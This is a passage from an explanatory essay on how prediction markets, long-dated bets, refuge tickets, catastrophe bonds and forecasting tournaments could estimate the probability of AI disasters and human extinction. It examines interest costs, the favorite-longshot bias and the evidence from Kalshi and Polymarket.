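A loan lets a trader hold a NO share without putting up its full price. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman 2026) reported that in September 2026 Kalshi asked the US derivatives regulator for permission to lend to its customers, though not for bets on sports or culture. The lender charges interest, so borrowing doesn't eliminate the cost of waiting, but it helps traders who can earn more than that interest elsewhere. Someone who can earn 10% elsewhere won't bet against an impossible event ten years away until YES costs 61 cents. If they can borrow half the stake at 5%, they will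 bet once YES costs about 53 cents.

Loans also make it harder to hold a position through a scare. Suppose a trader buys NO at 90 cents with 10 cents of their own and 80 cents of borrowed money. If alarming news pushes YES from 10 to 20 cents, the trader's own money is gone, and the lender will sell the NO share to recover the loan even if the alarm is false. Such forced sales push YES even higher.

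A more thorough remedy is to stake bonds instead of cash. The winner then receives a bond with its accumulated interest, and neither side gives up the safe return. Kalshi has taken a step in this direction. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* that Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' deposits and guarantees payment, will accept US government debt (Treasuries) as a deposit against losses. Traders keep earning interest on the Treasuries they post.

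Stakes in a stock index fund would suit traders who would otherwise invest in the stock market, but they change what the price measures. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance and would halve the value of the index. A YES share that pays one unit of the index if the disaster happens would then pay in units worth half as much, so its price would be 5.3% of a unit. If a dollar is worth twice as much to people after the disaster because they are half as rich, the two effects cancel and the price returns to 10%. They may not cancel in practice, since an AI disaster could hurt share prices much more or much less than it hurts ordinary people.

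### What remains after interest

Fees are probably the smallest remaining obstacle on a long contract, because traders pay them when they trade, not every year. They matter more when the possible profit is small. A 1-cent fee takes a quarter of the 4-cent gain on a NO share bought at 96 cents. Polymarket charges fees in many markets, but not in those on geopolitics and world events.

The platform might also fail before it pays. If traders see a 2% chance of that each year, a contract on an impossible event ten years away can stay at 18 cents, even if the platform pays as much interest on stakes as safe bonds do. It would have to pay more than safe bonds to compensate traders for this risk.

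The last obstacle is that many traders can earn more than bonds pay. In Maresca's simulation, the stock-like asset returned 10% a year on average, close to the long-run average for US shares. For a trader who expects that return and doesn't mind the risk, Kalshi's 3.5% interest lowers the ten-year price ceiling for a YES share on an impossible event only from 61 to 46 cents. Skilled bettors may lose even more potential profit by waiting. In an example from Page and Clemen, someone who makes 2% per trade earns over 10% from five trades in a row. The people best at spotting an overpriced YES share may therefore have the least reason to hold a NO share for years.

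## Why unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced

Unlikely outcomes (longshots) tend to be overpriced even in bets that settle within minutes, where waiting costs nothing. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, because likely outcomes (favorites) also tend to be underpriced.

To measure overpricing, researchers group contracts by price and count how often each group paid out. Suppose 1,000 contracts cost 5 cents each and 30 of them pay $1. The buyers spent $50 and got back $30, a loss of 40%, although the price was only 2 percentage points too high. The people on the other side paid 95 cents for shares that won 97% of the time, so they earned about 2%. Studies often report returns, which can make a small error in a low price look large.

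### Evidence from Kalshi and Polymarket

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 prices from Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025, all from the last ten days before a market closed. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Those who paid more than 50 cents made small profits. Capital lockup can't have affected these prices much, because ten days' interest on a dollar at 4% a year is about a tenth of a cent.

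They also fitted a straight line to the profits on YES shares. In cents, before fees, it is

average profit = 0.034 × price − 1.736

At 5 cents the average buyer loses 1.6 cents, so a 5-cent share pays out about 3.4% of the time. The line crosses zero near 51 cents, as expected if longshots are overpriced by as much as favorites are underpriced. The line implies a negative probability for any price below 1.7 cents, so it can't be right for the cheapest contracts.

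Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that the bias was fading, because the line for 2025 was flatter than the line for 2024. But the lines show no improvement at low prices. On the 2025 line, the payout rate of a 5-cent share is 3.3%, slightly below the 3.4% for 2024.

Polymarket's record is harder to interpret. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the averaging method. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, such as an election with a contract for each candidate. The table shows what buyers would have earned by holding their shares until settlement.

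| Price paid | Every dollar counts equally | Every contract counts equally | Every event counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5¢ | −17.9% | −0.5% | +8.0% |
| Below 10¢ | −19.3% | −6.3% | +4.1% |
| Below 20¢ | −8.9% | −14.9% | −4.9% |

Returns were worse on events with many contracts and on those where people spent the most. The 19.3% loss is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. A few large events can change it substantially, since one winning share bought at 1 cent pays for 99 losing ones.

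Returns on longshots also differ by topic. Buyers of political longshots lost 46% of the money they spent, or 16% when every contract counts equally. Buyers of sports longshots made money by both measures, though neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

YES shares can also be too expensive because traders favor betting on YES. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. Kalshi's political contracts fit this pattern. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to them shows YES shares overpriced at almost every price, including many above 50 cents. Both problems can make a YES share on a disaster too expensive.

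### Horse races, and markets without the bias

The psychologist Richard Griffith first described the bias in 1949, at American racetracks. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it using all 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer, equivalent to a share price of 1 cent or less, lost about 61% of the money bet. Betting at random lost 23%, because the track keeps part of the money, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. The paper found much the same pattern in Australia and Britain, where bookmakers set odds differently.

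Some markets don't overprice longshots. Snowberg and Wolfers cite studies of about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan that found no such bias. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study that found none on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* mentions research on baseball and ice hockey betting in which longshots were underpriced.

The bias can also reverse within a single topic. On Kalshi's weather contracts, Le found a calibration slope of 1.37 when settlement was more than a month away and 0.69 in the last hour. At a slope of 0.69, with no other bias, events priced at 10 cents happen about 18% of the time.

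### Misjudged odds or a taste for long shots

If a horse at 100 to 1 wins only 0.4% of the time, people who bet on it may overestimate its chances, or they may know the odds and enjoy a small chance of a big win. Snowberg and Wolfers show that data on simple bets can't separate these explanations, because each can fit any pattern of prices perfectly.

They therefore looked at combination bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Their model of misjudgment assumes that people first judge the chance that one horse wins, then the chance that the other comes second. If bettors instead like long odds, the odds of the whole combination should matter. Suppose one horse is at 4 to 1 and another is at 9 to 1. Simple bets on either lose about 18%, so if people misjudge each step, an exacta on the two should lose about the same in either order. If they like long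 odds, the exacta with the 9-to-1 horse first should lose more, because that order is less likely.

The misjudgment model predicted prices better. Its average error was 28% on 197,551 exactas (bets on the first two horses in order), against 34% for the taste model. On 137,756 bets on the first three horses, its error was 57%, against 100% for the taste model. But bettors who misjudge the combination as a whole would produce the same prices as bettors with a taste for long odds, so the test supports a specific kind of misjudgment, in which people overestimate the chance of each step.

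To reproduce Kalshi's prices, Bürgi and colleagues also had to assume that traders misjudge probabilities. In the version of the model they present, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so a 1% event looks 5.4% likely. Without this misjudgment, the model predicted that people who post offers and wait for someone to accept them would profit most on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on those contracts.

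Polymarket's data fit this account less well. If people mainly misjudge extreme probabilities, prices should be furthest off near zero and $1. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle of the range. Shares priced just above 35 cents paid out almost 6 percentage points less often than their price implied, while no error below 10 cents exceeded about half a point. It is also unclear why people would misjudge small probabilities in politics but not in sports.

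To test whether a taste for longshots explains the overpricing, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for accounts that habitually buy them. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases and lost 22% on them, while everyone else lost 20%. They take this as evidence against a stable group of gamblers who bear the losses. The similar returns are weaker evidence than they seem, because an overpriced share loses the same amount whoever buys it. The stronger evidence is that accounts without a strong habit made most of the purchases.

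Some buyers of longshots may have planned to sell early. In a subset of purchases that could be followed over time, longshots traded about 7% higher an hour after purchase, and still did a day later, but had lost 36% by settlement. The buyers couldn't necessarily have sold at those higher prices, but the pattern suggests that a longshot can stay overpriced, or become more so, for long enough to tempt a speculator.

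### Fees and minimum prices

Fees discourage people from correcting small errors. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), or about a third of a cent on a 5-cent share. This adds nearly 7% to what a YES buyer pays, which helps explain why buyers of cheap shares lose so much after fees. But the fee is too small to explain why the price itself is wrong, because the average error at 5 cents is almost five times as large. On Polymarket, longshot buyers lost about 21 cents per dollar even in markets without a fee.

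Minimum prices have a larger effect on very unlikely events. Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance can't trade at the event's true probability. Anyone who buys YES at 1 cent pays ten times the contract's expected value. This could matter a great deal for a contract on an extreme disaster, but it doesn't explain overpricing at 5 cents.

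More trading doesn't seem to remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it at every level of trading volume, and on Polymarket the most heavily traded longshots had the worst returns. One reason may be that the profit from correcting it is small and uncertain. On Kalshi, people who posted offers for shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. A trader would have to spread money over many contracts to earn that average reliably.

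### Traders who disagree

Longshots can be overpriced even if traders' beliefs are right on average. In Manski's model, traders stake everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. If their beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the average is 5%, but the price settles at about 9.1 cents, where 9.1% of traders still want YES. At 5 cents, half the traders would put all their money on YES, but the market balances at that price only if a twentieth of the money is on YES. The economist Mukhtar Ali used the same mechanism in 1977 to explain the longshot bias at racetracks.

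Other patterns of belief can put the average further from the price. At a price of 5 cents, the average belief could be close to 9.75% if 5% of traders are certain the event will happen and the rest put its probability just under 5%. It could be close to 0.25% if 95% of traders rule the event out and the rest put its probability just over 5%. Learning from the price doesn't necessarily correct it. If all traders move their beliefs only part of the way towards the price, the same traders stay on each side of it and the price doesn't change.

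Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that people rarely bet everything they have. With the logarithmic utility described earlier, traders whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 10% would set a price of 5 cents. Less cautious traders push prices towards 50 cents, which produces a longshot bias. More cautious traders push them towards zero or $1, which produces the opposite bias.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated how cautious real traders are by comparing market prices with 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest on American football. Prices were slightly further from 50 cents than the average forecast, which is consistent with traders being considerably more cautious than in the logarithmic case. They also compared a survey about the stock market with option prices, and moderate caution fitted best. Disagreement among traders this cautious would not make longshots overpriced.

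But the evidence comes mostly from events that were far from impossible, and from people who may differ from today's bettors. The median trade on Kalshi was $35. Someone who sets aside $35 for fun may well bet all of it on one side, as Manski assumes, so his model is more plausible for a small novelty contract than for a market where professionals manage most of their wealth. A contract on an AI disaster could easily be a small novelty contract.

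The two sides also disagree about whether the price matches the average belief. If people overestimate small chances, as Bürgi and colleagues suppose, a price can equal the average belief and still be far above the true probability.

### Too few disasters to learn from

Contracts on catastrophes usually trade at low prices, where the bias causes the largest percentage losses. One can adjust for the bias by measuring how much similar contracts were overpriced. This is feasible for sports and elections, because thousands of contracts have settled. It is harder for disasters, because few contracts have settled and almost none of them paid out.

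Suppose that disaster contracts trade at 5 cents and the true probability is 3.4%, as Kalshi's line suggests. It would take about 740 independent contracts for the difference to reach two standard errors. With one contract a year for 20 years, the chance of no disaster is 36% if the 5-cent price is right and 82% if the true probability is only 1%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the price was too high.

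Listing more contracts on the same risk wouldn't help much. Fifty contracts that would all pay out after one large AI disaster provide closer to one independent outcome than to fifty.

A short record can also make the bias look worse than it is. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not happening in a decade. Someone who studied only a decade without the disaster would see every YES buyer lose all they paid, and might conclude that the right price was zero.

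Even a precise correction from sports might not apply, because a YES share on a disaster can also serve as insurance, which raises its price without anyone making a mistake. Bets on a football game rarely serve that purpose. (All of this concerns disasters that leave people able to collect; payout asymmetry makes extinction contracts a different problem.)

### Correcting a 5-cent price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a survivable disaster happens within a year trades at 5 cents, and safe bonds return 4%. The interest traders would give up is enough by itself to leave that price uncorrected if the true probability is anywhere from 1.2% to 5.2%.

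We can add a longshot correction by putting 1.2 and 5.2 cents, the lowest and highest prices the contract might have if nobody had to wait, into Kalshi's line. Using these prices avoids counting the cost of waiting twice, because the line comes from contracts with ten days or less to run. The correction lowers the top of the range to 3.6%, but it gives no useful lower limit because the bottom falls below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

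Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a line to 16,433 prices from events with only one contract, which are a better match for a question about a single disaster. Using this line makes the correction much smaller, and the range becomes 0.7% to 4.8%. This estimate is very uncertain because the standard error of the line's constant is slightly larger than the constant itself.

Le's slopes offer another correction. They convert a price P into a probability p by raising the odds to a power b, the calibration slope:

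p / (1 − p) = (P / (1 − P))^b

This version assumes no other bias. The slopes for contracts more than a month from settlement already include some effect of waiting. The formula therefore applies directly to the 5-cent price and gives a single figure.

| Correction | Probability behind a 5-cent price |
|---|---|
| Waiting only | 1.2% to 5.2% |
| Waiting, then Kalshi's line for all contracts | 0% to 3.6% |
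| Waiting, then Kalshi's line for single-contract events | 0.7% to 4.8% |
| Le's average slope (1.32) | 2.0% |
| Le's slope for politics (1.73) | 0.6% |
| Le's slope for entertainment (0.96) | 5.6% |

Most of these corrections give a probability below 5%, but the estimate for politics is about a ninth of the estimate for entertainment. No AI disaster contracts have settled, so we can't confirm which category is the closer match, though politics may seem closer because its contracts also attract people with strong opinions and often take months to settle. A price of 5 cents is already at the edge of Le's data, so applying Le's formula to a disaster priced at 2 cents would be an extrapolation. At that price, Kalshi's line would give a probability of about 0.3%, even before any allowance for waiting.

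## Bets paid in advance and contracts on survivable events

Someone who expects extinction can't collect on a bet afterwards, but they can take the money first and repay it if they turn out to be wrong. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky, whose fear of AI he finds fanciful, $100 on these terms. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins as long as any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface. If Caplan dies first, his heirs collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes over the debt if they inherited more than $200 from him.

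Each man therefore gets something he can enjoy if he is right. But the terms are much weaker evidence of their beliefs than one might expect from the stakes.

### The interest rate inside the bet

Turning $100 into $200 over 13 years requires a real return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Caplan calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without betting.

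Suppose that the pessimist can't borrow and discounts future money at 2% a year. A certain payment of $200 in 13 years costs them $200 / 1.02^13 today, or about $155. They only have to pay if humanity survives, so if q is their probability of extinction by 2030, the expected cost is (1 − q) × $155. Accepting $100 makes sense if that cost is at most $100, which requires q to be at least 35%. The threshold depends heavily on how much the pessimist prefers money now:

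| Annual discount rate | Lowest chance of extinction at which to accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

A person who accepts may be very worried or merely impatient.

If the pessimist can borrow, the bet gives no information about the probability of extinction. A bank loan of $100 at a real rate of 3% would grow to $147 by 2030, and the borrower wouldn't have to repay that after extinction either. The bet has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $200 in 2030 and the loan (1 − q) × $147, so the loan is cheaper for anyone who sees some chance of survival. Fear of extinction may affect whether someone wants money now, but not which of the two debts they should choose. The economist Scott Sumner made this point under Caplan's post, asking whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended.

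Caplan's side of the bet is equally hard to interpret. If he also discounts at 2%, he should accept whenever he thinks he is at least 65% likely to be paid. That leaves up to 35% for extinction, default and the possibility that everyone forgets the bet. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong view of his own. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted someone with that record to bet on humanity's survival.

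### Ten thousand euros until the end of 2027

In 2024 Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a larger bet of the same type. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 plus US inflation. Doubling the money in about 3.7 years implies a real interest rate of 21% a year. At a 2% discount rate and with no access to loans, the bet would make sense for Colbourn only if he put the chance of extinction at 46% or more, and he put it at roughly 50%.

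Several people told Colbourn he had made a bad deal. One estimated that he could borrow $10,000 at about 11% a year and repay about $15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10%, with no cap on future increases. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. Someone with those motives might accept a high interest rate even if they thought extinction was fairly unlikely.

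Grilo mostly considered whether Colbourn would pay. He expected shares to return 5% a year in real terms, so he needed to receive about 60% of the promised money to come out ahead, and he expected to receive 90%. He estimated the extinction risk at one in ten million a year, far too low to affect the terms.

Collateral would protect the optimist, but it would defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if he had never bet. Without collateral, the optimist is lending to someone who sees little reason to save for repayment. Colbourn considered pledging his house, but someone who had asked a lawyer told him that a court might not enforce the contract. He relied on his reputation instead.

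Prices in a large market for such bets would still be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky once proposed a market in which people who expect an early apocalypse would receive an ounce of gold a year until their predicted date, then repay two ounces a year. Hanson objected that it would just reproduce interest rates, which combine people's beliefs about the future with their preference for having things sooner. Yudkowsky has since rejected the idea, as Fox notes in *Bets on an Extreme Future*.

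### Refuge tickets

Hanson proposed trading something that keeps its value as close to the end as possible. On Overcoming Bias, he described a refuge, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs would live there. A refuge ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a set period. Because the owner would receive safety instead of dollars, the ticket solves part of the payout problem.

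A ticket's price would also reflect interest rates, general wealth and the value of a place to stay. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic resort that offers little protection. He uses the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket as a disaster indicator. In simplified form,

refuge price / resort price = 1 + (p × s × V) / L

where L is the price of a resort ticket, p is the chance of a disaster during the stay, s is how much a ticket improves its owner's chance of surviving one, and V is what the owner would pay to survive.

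Say a resort ticket costs $5,000, a refuge ticket costs $7,000, and buyers value survival at $2 million. If the refuge ticket raises the chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points, the prices imply a 0.2% chance of disaster. If it raises the chance of survival by only 5 points, the prices imply a 2% chance of disaster. This increase in the chance of survival, s, depends on whether ticket owners can reach the refuge in time and whether the staff let them in. A reader of the original proposal predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began.

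Hanson suggests several ways to reduce these problems, such as selling tickets at different priority levels so that latecomers don't leave places empty. But a more basic problem is that a refuge might not protect people from an AI. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters rate AI as the most likely cause of extinction partly because it could hunt down survivors. If a refuge offers no protection from such an AI, the two tickets should cost the same however likely extinction is.

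### A ladder of death tolls

Another approach is to list contracts on AI disasters of increasing size, such as 1,000 deaths and 10,000 deaths, and extrapolate from their prices to the probability that everyone dies. People can easily collect on the contracts for smaller disasters. The extrapolation usually relies on a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, reports that many kinds of disasters seem to follow this pattern. For wars and earthquakes, he finds that most of the expected harm comes from events that kill most people on Earth.

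Small pricing errors in contracts with low death thresholds become large errors at the highest thresholds. The table starts from an assumed price of 10 cents for a contract on at least 1,000 deaths and extends the power law to 8 billion deaths.

| Price of the contract on 10,000 deaths | Implied chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| 4¢ | 0.02% |
| 5¢ | 0.08% |
| 6¢ | 0.29% |

A difference of 2 cents changes the answer by a factor of 16. Favorite-longshot bias alone could cause an error that large, and real ladders have worse problems. In one Manifold series on AI disasters before 2029, traders put the probability of at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and of at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Each question had fewer than 15 traders.

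The rungs also need a consistent definition of an AI disaster. Some questions count only malfunctions, while others also count people's misuse of AI. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a pandemic counts if it starts with a pathogen designed with AI's help.

Even perfect prices on contracts for smaller disasters can't establish that the power law holds for the largest ones. Some people expect AI to cause few deaths until it can kill everyone. If they're right, these contracts would miss the main risk. Metaculus forecasters have estimated the probability that an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95%. Their median estimate was 50%, but a quarter said 15% or less and another quarter said 87.5% or more.

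### Warning signs and policies

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes contracts on events that happen often enough for traders to learn from, such as accidents in nuclear or biological laboratories. For AI, Fox suggests betting on milestones in safety research, or on how people will bet once they are closer to the event and know more.

Estimating the probability of extinction from the price of a near-miss contract requires knowing how often near misses lead to extinction. That rate could fall after a near miss, because a frightening accident may lead governments to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The price of a near-miss contract might therefore rise while the risk of extinction falls.

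The price of a contract on a policy can misstate the policy's probability if the policy affects humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a moratorium on new data centers at 20%, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a moratorium and a 50% chance without one. A dollar is worth more to her if the moratorium passes, because she is more likely to be alive to spend it. Her chance of winning a YES bet and surviving is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. If she keeps her cash, her chance of surviving to spend it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. She should therefore pay up to 18/58 of a dollar, or about 31 cents, for a YES share on an event she considers 20% likely.

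If traders like her set the price, it overstates the chance of a moratorium. Estimating their fear of doom from this distortion requires knowing how likely they really think a moratorium is. Even then, one could work out only the ratio between the two survival probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. The price would also be 31 cents if they were 45% and 25%. Money might also be worth less after a good policy, if safe AI then made nearly everything abundant, and that would lower the price.

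The exact wording of a policy contract matters too. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

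### Catastrophe bonds and AI insurance

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer pass the risk of a large disaster to investors. The investors put up money in advance, a trustee holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays the investors extra interest. If the disaster happens, the insurer receives some or all of the money. This avoids the repayment problem in Colbourn's bet, because the trustee already holds the money.

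Suppose a one-year bond costs $100 and pays 10% interest when safe bonds pay 4%, and investors lose everything if the disaster happens. If the disaster has probability p, the bond's expected payoff matches that of safe bonds when (1 − p) × $110 = $104, or p ≈ 5.5%. Investors usually want a higher expected return than safe bonds offer, so their estimate of p is probably lower.

Investors already buy bonds that cover cyberattacks. In January 2023, the insurer Beazley issued a $45 million bond that pays out if an attack costs Beazley more than $300 million. Forecasters in the institute's survey named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a major AI disaster, but the bond's price doesn't separate attacks in which AI played a decisive role from the rest. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance specifically for AI since 2018, but it covers companies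 against underperforming models, so its premiums reflect ordinary business losses, not mass deaths.

A bond for AI disasters could have layers, with some investors losing money after an act of misuse and others only after society collapses. The collapse layer would be the most interesting to price, but an insurer would have little reason to buy that protection if no courts, customers or banks were left afterwards. The price of any layer also doesn't reflect how far losses exceed the bond's limit, because investors lose the same principal in a disaster that costs twice the limit as in one that kills everyone.

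### Payment according to other people's answers

A contract can also settle on what people later believe. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The question covers extinction and fates worse than extinction, and 17 traders priced it at 38%. One commenter expected enormous hindsight bias. The experts will all live in a world where humanity survived, which may make the catastrophe seem less likely than it was.

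Organizers can pay forecasters sooner by scoring them against each other's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and those who come closest win prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to research it carefully too.

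But people can also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Anna always does the serious work, the others know that someone does, and they expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable answer.

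That last assumption fits AI extinction poorly, because people have reached very different answers after years of serious work. Someone who puts the risk at 30% but expects the other group's median to be 1% should report 1%. Karger and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. They also recommend large teams, so that useful information is unlikely to stay with one person, and anonymous membership to prevent collusion.

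They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the lottery group. Judged on the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel was slightly less accurate than the group rewarded for accuracy. People could estimate all ten quantities from recent data, but they can't do that for extinction.

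Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which forecasters report one after another and see all previous reports. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q is their report, q₀ is the report before theirs and r is the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 points if it ends at 25%, and loses 0.037 if it ends back at 10%. If everyone simply repeats 10%, they all earn nothing, so lazy agreement doesn't pay.

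The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports, so their forecast can stand in for the truth. Honesty is then the best strategy if others are honest, because a forecaster's best guess of what a better-informed person will conclude is what the forecaster believes now. This holds only if both would interpret the same evidence in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that all forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and hold clues that are independent of each other given the true outcome. Their method also needs many informed participants. A forecaster who thinks that later participants will misread the evidence can earn more by predicting the mistake.

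*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, and describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, but the traders had believed they were betting on the real results.

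### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to use such methods on extinction ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes too slowly, and that organizers should also score people on how well they predict each other's judgments. The tournament paid participants for these predictions, for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of nearer events, and almost none of the reward depended on being right about extinction.

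"Catastrophe" again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The median expert on AI put extinction at 3%. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AI with general human-level abilities arrives by 2070, their extinction estimate rose only to 1%, so most of their disagreement with the experts wasn't about whether such AI is possible.

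Neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These findings are weak evidence that the low estimates are right. If people tend to assume that others share their views, anyone far from the median will predict others' forecasts badly, whether or not they are right about AI.

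The sample may also have shaped the results. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half the experts dropped out. Question wording also had a large effect in a separate survey of the public, where people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. The institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more experience with probabilities.

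By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

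The experts' greater accuracy on AI questions doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Extending current trends gave better forecasts than the typical participant's. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

Questions about other people's forecasts can also confuse readers. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a later survey of AI experts, because of an error involving such a question. It is easy to misreport a prediction that most experts will say 10% as a prediction that the event is 10% likely.

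### The law, and incentives to cause harm

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act lets the derivatives regulator ban event contracts that it considers contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. A broad contract on AI-caused deaths would cover both AI malfunctions, which aren't on that list, and terrorist attacks using AI, which are. The categories are open to argument, since Kalshi offers many sports contracts even though gaming is on the list. Hanson thinks refuge tickets would avoid gambling laws altogether because they are claims on a physical service.

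Political objections can stop a market even if it is legal. Hanson helped to design a market on events in the Middle East that the US Defense Department planned to run. In 2003 two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism, and the department cancelled it the next day.

Critics worry that someone will cause a disaster to win a bet. One commenter on Fox's post pointed out that gamblers already bribe and injure athletes, and predicted that a large reward for catastrophe would soon lead someone to do something horrible. Another replied that anyone can already bet on oil prices and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists don't seem to fund themselves this way.

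A saboteur can't win more than other people have staked on NO. Small markets are therefore fairly safe, but their prices are also the least reliable. The danger is greatest for contracts with low death-toll thresholds, since one person might be able to kill 50 people but very few could kill a million. Policy contracts create similar but milder incentives, because opponents of a moratorium can bet against it and then win worried traders' money by blocking it.

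Insurance is less exposed to this problem because insurers normally require the buyer to have something to lose from the event. Bets like Caplan's create the opposite incentive, since he gets his $200 only if the world survives.

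## Why both extinction risk and rapid growth should raise real interest rates

Hanson objected that a market where gold is repaid if the apocalypse doesn't happen would just reproduce interest rates. If so, we can look at interest rates directly. Someone who buys a government bond gives up money now for money later, much as Caplan did, and has the same reason to care whether anyone will be around to spend it.

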